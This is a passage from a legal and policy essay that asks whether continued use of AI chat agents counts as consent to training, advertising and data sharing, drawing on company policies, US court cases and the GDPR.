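Anthropic can train on two kinds of chat even if Marta has opted out. The first is any conversation that its safety systems flag. Consent seems irrelevant here, as it would be odd to let someone misusing the agent opt out of the company's efforts to detect misuse. The second is any conversation in which she rates an answer. If Marta clicks the thumbs-up next to the advice about glucose meters, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, including the diagnosis, and may train on it after removing the link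 to her user ID. Clicking a thumbs-up is a more definite act than carrying on, but users can easily think of it as a comment on one answer.

### Other developers' defaults

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They read 28 documents, including the privacy policies, the pages these linked to and the companies' FAQs, and coded them using categories from California's consumer privacy law, which all six companies have to follow. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in training.

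The word "appeared" matters because a study of documents can establish what companies allow themselves to do, but not what they do. The researchers also found that the policies often left out essential information. This is a problem if users should understand what they're agreeing to. Marta can hardly be blamed for not knowing what a team of researchers couldn't be sure of after reading 28 documents.

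In 2025, Google saved adults' conversations with its Gemini agent, and could use them to improve its AI, unless the user turned off a setting called Keep Activity. Even with the setting off, Google kept chats for up to 72 hours. It kept chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years, separately from the user's account, and deleting the account's activity didn't delete them.

### Advertising

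Meta has relied on continued use more openly than OpenAI or Anthropic. In October 2025, it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they saw on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta notified users beforehand and left out the European Union, the UK and South Korea at first. Elsewhere, users could adjust their general ad preferences, but the only way to keep Meta from using their AI chats like this was not to talk to its AI.

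Meta's notice makes its case for consent stronger than one based on silence alone. A user who read the notice and kept chatting knew what would happen, roughly like Puryear's guest, who hears the host's announcement and stays past ten. But many users had been on Meta's apps for years before the AI arrived, and some may have skipped the notice.

Meta also said it wouldn't use conversations about some sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics, to show ads. If Marta told Meta's AI about her diabetes, that promise should cover it. It's less clear whether the promise would apply if she asked only for a stew with less sugar, since Meta has to decide which conversations count as being about health.

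OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that the company was aiming for $2.4 billion in advertising revenue that year. On 30 April, OpenAI published a privacy policy that explicitly described for the first time receiving purchase data from advertisers and sharing users' information with outside marketing partners.

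These are separate flows of data. In the first, OpenAI receives data from advertisers. If the company that made Marta's glucose meter advertises on ChatGPT, it could tell OpenAI that she bought one, and OpenAI could use this to measure how well the ads work. She never typed that information into the chat, so it's hard to see how her messages could have given anyone permission to share it.

In the second flow, OpenAI sends data out to advertise its own products on other companies' sites. It shares identifiers such as a cookie number, an IP address or a scrambled version of a user's email address, along with basic facts such as whether she signed up for the free plan. OpenAI acknowledges that some American states' laws class this as targeted advertising, and users can opt out. This opt-out is separate from the one for training, so a user who turns training off may think she has dealt with her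 privacy when she has made only one of several choices.

### Agents with access to other accounts

Someone who only types to an agent chooses what to tell it in each message, but she has less control once she connects her email. Anthropic says Claude can increasingly carry out longer tasks and work with other companies' apps and services. The company's terms cover the actions Claude takes on a user's behalf as well as its answers.

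An agent partway through a long task could collect data and act while its user is asleep. She may not have sent any new message to interpret as consent, so the provider can cite only the fact that she hasn't disconnected her accounts.

OpenAI puts "data from connected services" in the same category as a user's prompts, and its policy allows training on that category unless the user opts out. Anthropic says it doesn't train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but this exclusion doesn't cover material copied directly into the conversation, such as a letter from Marta's clinic.

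Much of the data in a connected account is about other people. Marta's inbox contains messages from her sister, who may never have used an AI agent. Under Anthropic's terms, Marta guarantees that she has all the permissions needed for the company to process what she submits and for Claude to share material at her direction. Few people could honestly guarantee that for a whole inbox. Marta can't consent on her sister's behalf by continuing to use the agent, even if doing so counts as consent to the use of her own words.

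Connected agents also involve more companies. Anthropic revised its privacy policy in July 2026 to describe what it shares with an outside service when a user connects one, and what it gets back. Anthropic published the new version a month before it took effect, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026). But the outside service handles the data under its own privacy policy, as ThePrint's *Claude maker Anthropic to ask some users for govt-issued IDs* (2026) explains. OpenAI tells users to make sure they understand its partners' terms before sharing information with them. That is reasonable advice for someone who connects one calendar, but it is much harder to follow when an agent compares glucose meters at several shops in a minute.

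In the original example, the agent recommended a meter and Marta bought it. A connected agent could buy the meter itself, and Anthropic's terms would make her responsible for the purchase, as they do for all actions Claude takes for her. A provider could then influence her spending without having to persuade her.

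## Do American courts treat continued use as agreement?

American courts sometimes treat continued use as agreement. A judge may have to decide whether a user accepted a contract, agreed to be recorded, or gave up the confidentiality of what she typed. The law has a different test for each, so the same messages can count as agreement in one lawsuit and not in another.

### Contracts made by browsing and clicking

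Most of the contract cases are about arbitration. A customer sues, the company replies that its terms of service require disputes to go to a private arbitrator, and the judge has to decide whether she accepted those terms. These rulings don't settle whether anyone consented to data use, but a provider that relies on its terms to justify training has to show that users accepted them under the same test.

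Courts classify online contracts by how the user supposedly agrees. With a *clickwrap*, she ticks a box or clicks a button marked "I agree". A *scrollwrap* also makes her scroll through the terms first. With a *browsewrap*, she supposedly accepts the terms just by using the site. A *sign-in wrap*, which is somewhere in between, puts a short notice and a link to the terms near a button she has to press anyway, such as "Sign up".

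The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, wrote in *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (2025) that courts routinely enforce clickwraps and consistently refuse to enforce browsewraps. OpenAI's sentence "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms" would be a browsewrap if it appeared only in the terms, which Marta has never opened. To bind her, the company would need a notice on a screen she saw.

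For a sign-in wrap to form a contract under California law, the website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows she accepts them. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks categories such as "sign-in wrap" are useless. He points out in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025) that the judges in Chabolla's case picked a category for the website and then applied the usual principles anyway.

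Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription in January 2020 from ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. She paid $39 for the first month, after which the subscription would renew at $79. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed California's gyms and started again about a year later. She sued, and ClassPass tried to send the case to arbitration. She had clicked through three screens that mentioned its terms in small grey type, with the link in blue. Two of the three judges held that none of the screens bound her to those terms.

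| Screen | Notice | Button | Majority's objection | Judge Bybee's dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email address | "By clicking 'Sign up with Facebook' or 'Continue,' I agree" | "Continue" | The notice was below a Facebook button that she had no reason to look at | It was in the same box as the buttons, on a page of only 107 words |
| 2. Name | "By signing up you agree" | "Continue" | There was no "sign up" button | The wording could have been clearer, but it was good enough |
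| 3. Payment | "I agree to the Terms of Use" | "Redeem now" | Nothing told her that pressing the button meant agreeing | She had just entered her card details and knew she was signing up |

ClassPass asked the judges to consider the whole sequence, but the majority answered that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Bybee thought that anyone who had seen three notices and then paid had clearly agreed. He also warned that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results".

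Bybee is probably right that most people who buy a subscription online realise it comes with terms. But the majority's rule makes the company responsible for unclear wording, which it can fix by changing a few words.

The Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) followed less than two months later. JustAnswer's customers paid up to $5 to ask an expert a question, and the company enrolled them in a subscription that cost at least $46 a month. Some of its payment pages had the words "I agree", a pre-ticked box and a "Connect now" button. The court held that this wasn't enough, because the page didn't explain which action would count as agreeing. It gave "By chatting" as one example of a phrase that could have explained this.

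So a provider could apparently display "By chatting, you agree to our Terms" prominently next to the message box, and each user who saw it and sent a message would be accepting a contract. The Ninth Circuit doesn't object to treating chatting as agreement, as long as users are told that it counts as agreement.

JustAnswer had a notice under its chat box telling users that a "Disclaimer" covered their conversation. The notice didn't help the company because it appeared only after people had signed up, and users had to click a second link to reach the actual terms.

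Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the court's opinion and a separate one arguing that the rule it applied was wrong. Under traditional contract law, the meaning of a person's conduct depends on what others can reasonably infer from it, and nobody has to tell her in advance what it will mean. Nelson preferred the approach of the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. Under that approach, a person can accept terms by taking a benefit if she knew or should have known of the terms and understood that the company would treat taking it as agreement. This is much closer to Puryear's view of the restaurant customer who ought to expect a bill. Continued use is more likely to count as agreement in New York than in California, though even in New York the user must have had some reason to know about the terms.

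In August 2026, Beth Labson Freeman, a federal judge in San Jose, applied the California rules to a chatbot. A user of xAI's Grok had brought a privacy class action, and xAI wanted to move it to Texas under its terms of service. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* reports that Freeman refused because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen gave conspicuous enough notice to form a contract. The user therefore hadn't agreed to the terms by typing questions into Grok. Freeman accepted that he should have expected some terms, but according to Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, she called xAI's claim that the notice was directly beneath the query box "patently untrue". She didn't rule on his privacy claims.

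ClassPass won *Blackburn v. ClassPass* (April 2026), a case very similar to the one it lost. The plaintiff had opened her account through Facebook in 2019 and reactivated it in 2023. The notice on the sign-up screen referred to "sign up with Facebook", while the button read "continue with Facebook", much the same mismatch as on Chabolla's second screen. Judge Orrick, of the federal trial court in northern California, nevertheless held that Blackburn had agreed, partly because the page had a bold "Sign up" heading.

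In *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*, Goldman complains that Orrick never cited the JustAnswer decision. He also complains that Orrick relied on consumers' expectations without citing evidence of them. The second complaint seems more serious for real consent, because researchers could measure what a "reasonably prudent" user notices on a screen, but judges mostly guess.

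### When the terms change

Both OpenAI and Anthropic treat the next message after a change as acceptance of the new terms. The Ninth Circuit rejected an extreme version of this argument in *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007). Talk America took over Joe Douglas's long-distance telephone service and posted a new contract on its website, with extra charges and an arbitration clause, allegedly without telling him. He went on using the service for four years. The court held that he hadn't accepted the new contract, because he couldn't agree to an offer he didn't know about, and customers don't have to keep checking a company's website for changes.

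Courts are much more likely to treat continued use as agreement if the company tells the customer about the change and explains that continuing will mean accepting it. By that standard, OpenAI's 30 days' notice of harmful changes is more likely to hold up than its rule that other changes take effect when posted. Anthropic's claim to bind people who haven't seen its post looks weak. Its users visit its website far more often than Douglas visited Talk America's, but they go there to chat rather than to reread the contract.

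However, Goldman told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that courts are "inconsistent on this issue". One plaintiff in another suit against xAI opened his account in March 2009. The plaintiffs say that the terms in force then had no clause binding users to later revisions. If so, he never gave the earlier agreement that Edward's argument about silent board members depends on.

A valid contract change can also break consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, brought a case in 2004 against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. The FTC alleged that Gateway rented the information to marketers anyway, then revised its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it already held. The settlement required Gateway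 to get customers' express consent before applying such a change to data it had already collected.

The FTC repeated the warning for AI companies in nonbinding guidance in February 2024. It said a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it started using people's data for AI training and told them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

The FTC has good reason to single out retroactive changes. A user who hears about a new policy can be more careful about what she types next, but she can't take back what she typed under the old one. Anthropic's 2025 change mostly avoided this problem because it asked existing users to choose and didn't apply to old chats unless someone reopened them.

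Reopened threads are harder to judge. Anthropic announced that the new rules would cover them, so the change wasn't "surreptitious." It is less clear whether clicking "Accept" on a pop-up is clear enough permission to use old messages.

### Staying on the line

Staying on the line after hearing "this call may be recorded" is probably the most familiar example of consent by continued use. Federal wiretap law generally lets someone record a conversation if one party agrees, while California requires the consent of everyone on a confidential call. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court explained that a business can comply by telling callers at the start of the call that it will record them. A caller who hears the warning knows she will be recorded if she keeps talking, and can hang up before revealing anything.

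The warning also helps the business because it gives the parties reason to expect recording. California's definition of a confidential call excludes any call that the parties may reasonably expect to be recorded.

The warning meets most of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. It tells the caller about the recording, and hanging up is easy. Hanging up may have serious consequences if she is calling the only company that can restore her electricity, but for most calls it doesn't.

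The warning has to come first, though. Florentino Javier answered questions about his medical history in an online form for an insurance quote on Assurance IQ's website. He alleged that another company's software recorded what he did on the page as he did it. After filling in the form, he pressed a button beside a notice that pressing it meant agreeing to the privacy policy. The trial judge thought this later agreement covered the earlier recording. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), the Ninth Circuit disagreed, predicting that California's highest court would require consent before the recording starts.

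This makes continued use harder to defend as consent, because a user can't continue until she has already sent something. If Marta consents by sending her second message, her consent comes too late for the first. A provider can avoid this by giving clear notice before anyone types, but then the consent depends mostly on the notice.

### AI on the call

California's wiretap law distinguishes between participants in a conversation and outsiders. In one old case, a man recorded his own telephone call and later played the tape to others. He wasn't liable, because each person on a call knows the other is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone listen in on a call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court allowed a claim against the listener, who was an "unannounced second auditor" of the call.

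*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.*, a 2025 case in the Northern District of California, concerned whether an AI company that handles another business's calls is more like the tape recorder or the listener. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's to order a pizza. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave her name, address and credit card number. Taylor alleged that she was talking to an AI system run by ConverseNow, which takes orders for restaurants and uses the calls to improve its products, and that nobody had told her.

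ConverseNow argued that it was only a tool that Domino's used, and that there is "no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Judge Susan Illston let the case go ahead. She held that a company counts as an outsider if it is *capable* of using the conversation for its own purposes, and that sharing card details was enough, at that stage of the case, to make the call confidential. If Taylor's complaint is accurate, her continuing to talk showed only that she was willing to talk to Domino's.

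Judge Rita Lin had used the same capability test earlier that year in *Ambriz v. Google*. The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon that used Google's AI. Lin let them proceed on the theory that Google was an outsider because it could use the calls to improve its models, whether or not it did. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes how lawyers have since extended this kind of claim from call centres to workplaces and restaurant phone systems.

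Otter.ai makes an assistant that joins online meetings and transcribes them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* says the people suing Otter are meeting participants who had no Otter accounts. They allege that Otter recorded them without their consent and used the recordings to train its models. Otter replied that it was working for the account holder.

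In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main wiretapping claims to proceed and dismissed some others, including the computer-hacking claims, as MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Lee decided only that the complaint was plausible. Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's facts are true. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by presenting it as a finding that Otter had eavesdropped.

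According to Clifford Chance, Lee also required the plaintiffs to give details of what they had discussed, because calling a conversation "private" or "sensitive" wasn't enough to show that it was confidential. Marta could easily meet this requirement if somebody intercepted her messages about diabetes, but perhaps not if she had only asked for a stew recipe.

The Otter case also shows that one person's continued use does little to establish anyone else's consent. The host of a meeting may be happy to use the assistant, but California requires everyone's consent. A guest who sees the assistant on the list of participants and stays is a bit like a caller who stays on the line after hearing that the call is being recorded. She has some reason to expect a transcript, but not to expect that Otter will train on it.

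Even that argument can't be made for Granola, a notetaker that runs invisibly on one participant's computer. A complaint filed in July 2026 quotes Granola's website as advertising that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." People who don't know about the software can't agree to it by staying in the meeting.

Federal law is more favourable to AI companies. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, callers to dental clinics complained that the telephone company RingCentral had used AI to transcribe and analyse their calls. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed their claim in January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), because the federal act has an exception for what telephone companies do in the ordinary course of business. According to Inside Class Actions, the judge thought refining the AI with call data was "at minimum incidental" to providing the service. In California, using conversations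 to improve an AI system helped make ConverseNow an outsider, but the Illinois judge treated it as part of running a telephone service. Because the exception applied, the judge didn't have to decide whether the callers had consented.

### Trackers on ChatGPT

When Marta writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI is the other party to the conversation, so she would have trouble arguing that it eavesdrops on her messages. Lawyers who bring wiretap claims against chatbot companies therefore concentrate on who else receives the messages. Many websites contain trackers, pieces of code that send advertising companies such as Meta and Google information about what visitors do.

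A ChatGPT user in California, Amargo Couture, alleges that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her queries to both of those companies. In July 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in San Diego to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture had consented by accepting the privacy policy (MediaPost, *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit*, 2026). In papers filed in August, OpenAI argued that all her claims fail because she "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", which it says state that users' prompts may go to third parties. The motion was still pending when MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) appeared on 21 August. If the motion fails, Couture will still have to prove that the disclosures happened.

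OpenAI's argument fits badly with its own terms, which exclude the privacy policy from the agreement. The two don't contradict each other, since a caller can consent to a recording without signing a contract, and a privacy policy might work as a similar warning. But a privacy policy is much easier to miss than a recorded warning. *Javier* also suggests that OpenAI would have to show that Couture agreed before she typed the queries.

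Other providers face similar allegations. Grok users claim that xAI shared their conversations with Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising (Kim, 2026, *Grok Chatbot Shares Private Info With Tech Cos., Suit Says*). In a suit filed in September 2026, two ChatGPT users allege that workers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, thinks the Otter ruling gives an early indication of how courts might treat ChatGPT and Grok. The ruling may not be a close guide, because Otter's users were talking to each other, while ChatGPT's users talk to the chatbot itself.

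Companies have also won some of these cases, at least for now. A California judge dismissed a suit that accused Google of tracking private communications through its Gemini assistant, because the plaintiffs hadn't specified what data Google accessed. The plaintiffs may try again, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*.

A September 2026 ruling for Meta better supports the view that accepting terms counts as consent. The plaintiff claimed that Meta's messaging services secretly captured "voiceprints", records of what makes a person's voice distinctive. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the judge dismissed the case because the plaintiff had agreed to let Meta use his personal data when he signed up. Dougherty would probably ask for more, because on his account of scope, agreeing to the use of "personal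 data" is rather weak evidence that a person meant to allow an analysis of his voice.

### Confidentiality

A user's agreement with a provider can also affect what she can withhold from other people. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing securities fraud charges, used Claude to prepare his defence after he received a grand jury subpoena and hired lawyers. Claude's reports outlined his defence strategy, and he later gave them to his lawyers. FBI agents seized the reports when they raided his home. His lawyers tried to get them back by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice.

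Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner* in February 2026. His first reason was that Claude isn't a lawyer. He also reasoned that Heppner couldn't have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect his conversations, train on them and disclose them to "governmental regulatory authorities".

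Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree that Heppner had to lose, because the same questions put to Google or a knowledgeable friend wouldn't have been privileged either. But they think Rakoff should have stopped after deciding that Claude wasn't a lawyer. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar policies, and lawyers routinely keep privileged documents there. On Rakoff's reasoning, a client might lose privilege by drafting a letter to her lawyer in an online word processor.

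They also argue that courts have usually looked at what people actually expect. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee who read her personal email on a work computer kept her attorney-client privilege despite her employer's monitoring policy. In 2024, the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Rakoff, held that Google's terms of service "did not extinguish" a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government.

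The Second Circuit was deciding a different question, whether the Constitution protected the emails from a government search. A private diary has that protection without being privileged, so Rakoff's decision doesn't directly conflict with the earlier one. But both questions depend on what a user could reasonably expect, and it is odd that a company's standard terms left that expectation intact in one case and helped destroy it in the other.

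Curl and Kshirsagar concede that an AI agent may differ from ordinary online storage in one way, because the provider may train on what users type. They consider it an open question whether a model memorising a document counts as disclosure. That seems a better question for a judge than whether a privacy policy permits disclosure in general, because almost every policy does.

On the day Rakoff decided the case, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a litigant's exchanges with ChatGPT. The two rulings can be reconciled. The Michigan one concerned the work product doctrine, which covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit, and the litigant had no lawyer who could have directed the work. Heppner's own work product claim failed because his lawyers conceded that they hadn't told him to use Claude. Telling almost any outsider can also destroy privilege, while work product protection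 usually survives unless the material reaches the opponent or is likely to. A provider's privacy policy therefore matters much less in a case like the Michigan one.

### The same user in three lawsuits

Suppose Marta signed up through a page with a faint notice like Grok's and has never opened the terms or the privacy policy. If she sues her provider in California, the provider probably can't hold her to its arbitration clause. If she sues over a tracker, much depends on whether anyone clearly told her about it before she typed. But if she asked the agent for help in a dispute with her clinic, and the clinic's lawyers want to read the chats, a judge who follows Rakoff could count the privacy policy against her even though she never opened it.

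In each case, the judge would ask what a reasonable person in her position should have understood. Her private thoughts would matter about as little as Mary O'Brien's did when she held up her arm. The results differ partly because the burden of proof falls on different sides. A company enforcing its terms has to prove that she agreed to them, whereas someone claiming privilege has to prove that her communication was confidential. When the only evidence is that she kept typing, the side with the burden tends to lose.

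## Why do data protection laws ask for more than continued use?

The American cases mostly depend on what a company showed a user before she continued using its service. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, a company can use personal data only if it has one of the legal grounds the regulation lists. Consent is one of these grounds, and a company that relies on it has to prove that the user consented.

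A record that someone signed up may not meet this burden. ADVANT Beiten's *Privacy Ticker August 2026* (2026) describes a German case about advertising emails in which the sender had recorded the recipient's email address, along with IP addresses and dates from the sign-up. The court held that these records weren't enough because they didn't show what the person had agreed to. A log of Marta's messages about stew would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't show that she had agreed to training.

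### The elements of consent

Suppose Marta lives in Lyon, so the GDPR protects her. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, she can withdraw it.

Marta's consent is *freely given* only if she can refuse without suffering for it. Under Article 7, courts must pay particular attention to whether a company makes its service conditional on data use that the service doesn't need. An agent can answer questions about stew without training on them, so a provider that told Marta to accept training or leave would have trouble showing that her consent was freely given.

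*Specific* means that she agrees to particular purposes, so her consent to training doesn't cover advertising. This is the legal counterpart of the philosophers' point about scope.

To be *informed*, she must know at least who will use her data and what for. If the request for consent is part of a document that also covers other things, the company must make the request stand out and use plain language. In *15 O 472/22* (2025), the court Landgericht Berlin II ordered Google to stop using a sign-up process to get consent that was neither voluntary nor informed. The consent covered people's web and app activity, their YouTube history and personalised ads.

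The requirement that consent be *unambiguous* is the hardest for continued use to meet. Recital 32, one of the explanatory notes that courts use to interpret the GDPR, accepts conduct that clearly indicates agreement in its context, but excludes "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity". The GDPR is therefore stricter than Simmons, who thinks his board members consent by saying nothing when the chairman asks for objections.

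Finally, withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it. If Marta could consent by typing a message, it's hard to see what equally easy act would withdraw that consent. She could stop typing, but people stop typing for many reasons. Withdrawal also doesn't make earlier uses of her data unlawful, so it wouldn't necessarily undo training that had already happened.

### A lottery and a ticked box

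The leading case on ambiguity is *Planet49*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2019. A German company had run an online lottery whose entry form had two boxes. To enter, people had to tick the first box, which allowed sponsors to contact them with offers. The second box was already ticked and allowed cookies that tracked their browsing for advertising, but they could untick it and still enter.

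The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent to the cookies. Someone who left it ticked might not have read the text beside it, or even noticed it, and nobody could establish afterwards whether they had. Pressing the entry button wasn't consent to the cookies either, because people pressed it to enter the lottery.

Sending a message to an AI agent is a lot like pressing that button. The training toggle in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up was on by default, much like the second box, and would probably fail the same test if Anthropic had to rely on consent under the GDPR.

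The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, wrote in its 2020 guidelines on consent that scrolling or swiping through a page can never be a clear affirmative action. It also wrote that people don't signal agreement merely by continuing to use a website as normal. Its main reason is that companies can't distinguish these actions from everything else people do on a page.

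The Board accepts many forms of consent. It says people could agree by waving at a smart camera or turning a phone in a figure of eight, provided the company clearly explains what the gesture means. So an agent could presumably ask Marta in the chat whether the provider may train on the conversation, and she could consent by typing "yes".

A prominent notice next to the message box saying "By chatting, you agree to our Terms" might form a contract in California. In Europe it almost certainly wouldn't produce consent to data use, because the Board says a company can't obtain consent through the same action that accepts its general terms. The drawback is that a user who reads the notice, is happy with it and keeps chatting hasn't consented under the GDPR, even though she has on Puryear's account and probably on most people's. That seems acceptable, since the provider can easily ask her a separate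 question.

### Messages about health

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from using sensitive data, such as data about health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception is *explicit* consent, which the European Data Protection Board interprets as an express statement of agreement, so even clear conduct isn't enough.

A German court recently applied this rule to Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. Users had to confirm a notice before they first used the chatbot. Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026) quotes the notice, which told users that My AI could use what they typed to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including ads. Snap argued that it had a legitimate interest in using the data and that it didn't process sensitive data.

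In September 2026, Cologne's regional court ordered Snap to stop using users' chats with its chatbot for advertising without a legal basis. Föhlisch quotes the court's reasoning in *LG Köln*. The chatbot greeted new users by saying they could ask it all sorts of questions, which encouraged them to share personal information. A page elsewhere advised them not to share anything sensitive, but the judges thought most users would never see it. Snap therefore needed explicit consent for sensitive data, even when users volunteered it, and could not rely on a legitimate interest instead.

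Rijo (2026) reports in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* that the judges adopted reasoning from two data protection authorities. Hesse (2026) notes in *Landgericht Köln* that the judgment wasn't yet final in mid-October. If it stands, it will weaken the case of anyone relying on continued use as consent, because Snap's users had seen a short notice that mentioned ads and had confirmed it before they typed anything, which is far more than Marta did.

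Article 9's exceptions don't include carrying out a contract. In one of the Board's examples, an airline needs a disabled passenger's explicit consent to use information about her health, even though she has asked it for help with travelling. Similarly, a provider may need Marta's explicit consent just to answer her question about diabetes and stew. She obviously wants the agent to read the question, and it would be odd to say that the provider wrongs her by letting it do so, so in this case the law seems to require more than morality does.

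### One message under OpenAI's policy

A practice can be lawful without consent. Consent is one of six legal bases in the GDPR for using ordinary personal data, and two of the other five matter most for AI agents. A company can use data when necessary to carry out a contract with the person. It can also rely on *legitimate interests*, its own or someone else's, if the use is necessary for those interests and the person's interests and rights don't outweigh them. The person can object to uses based on legitimate interests.

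OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (24 August 2026) gives a legal basis for each purpose. Suppose Marta has a free ChatGPT account and asks for the stew recipe.

| What OpenAI may do with her message | Legal basis it claims | How she can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer it | Contract | Not send it |
| Train models on it | Legitimate interests | Turn training off |
| Choose a generic ad to go below the reply | Legitimate interests | Pay for Plus, or take a free version with lower limits |
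| Use it later to personalise ads | Consent, where OpenAI asks for it | Say no, or withdraw consent later |

OpenAI doesn't treat Marta's continued use as consent to any of these. It claims that its interest in better models, which it says society shares, is strong enough to justify training on her recipe request. Because this claim doesn't depend on her consent, OpenAI can leave the training setting on by default without conflicting with *Planet49*.

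The claim could still fail. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the Board said that regulators weighing these interests should consider what people reasonably expect. It also said that describing a practice in a privacy policy isn't enough to make people expect it. This question resembles the dispute over whether Marta should realise that chatbots learn from their users, except that here her expectations are only one factor.

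OpenAI can take some encouragement from a case about Meta. In May 2025, Cologne's higher regional court refused to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that finds the decision convincing, reports that the court accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis for the training. The court knew that some posts might contain sensitive data but still thought Meta's interest prevailed. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* expects that conclusion to attract criticism. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts.

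The two Cologne decisions are hard to reconcile. The Meta case concerned training and the Snapchat case advertising, but the more important difference for Marta may be that Meta's users had published their posts, while she told an agent about her diabetes in a private chat. If a court applied the Snapchat reasoning to training, OpenAI couldn't rely on legitimate interests to train on that message, though it might still be able to for the recipe request.

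### Consent to personalised ads

OpenAI's use of consent for personalised advertising looks like the GDPR working as intended, but it has mostly yet to be put into practice. OpenAI brought ads to 31 European countries on 24 August 2026, but its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that personalised ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that this was still the case on 6 December. Marta therefore hasn't had the chance to agree or refuse.

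PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI has told European users it will ask each of them to opt in before personalisation begins. Whether their answers count as consent will depend on the design of the opt-in screen. Zoltan says that personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it. If the European screen also had personalisation switched on by default, it would be another pre-ticked box.

OpenAI's European policy also applies in the UK, and British law has kept the GDPR's definition of consent, but the help page's exclusion doesn't mention the UK. If British users get personalised ads by default, that would be hard to reconcile with the policy's claim that they consented.

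Generic ads still draw on the current chat and on details such as location, time of day and device type. OpenAI says it doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, so Marta might see one below the recipe but not below her question about diabetes. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, points out that OpenAI also relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for measuring how well ads perform. He adds that the policy is only OpenAI's own account of its legal position and that no regulator or court has endorsed it.

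### Agree or pay

Meta tried two other legal bases for personalised ads before it settled on consent. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* recounts that Meta first argued the ads were part of its contract with users. Regulators rejected this argument and fined Meta €390 million in January 2023. Meta then switched to legitimate interests, which failed after a Court of Justice ruling that July. In November 2023 it began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram to either consent to personalised ads or pay for a version without them.

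The July ruling gave Meta some support for this. The court said that people who refuse the data processing must be able to use an equivalent service without it, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Defenders of agree-or-pay add that nobody is entitled to a free social network, and that choosing ads over a monthly fee is an ordinary consumer choice, like buying a cheaper ticket with more restrictions.

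The Board disagreed in April 2024. It said that in most cases large platforms can't get valid consent by offering only those two options, and it urged them to add a free version without behavioural advertising, such as one with ads based on the page a person is reading. It was concerned that people shouldn't have to pay for their right to data protection. People may also depend on a platform because their friends are there.

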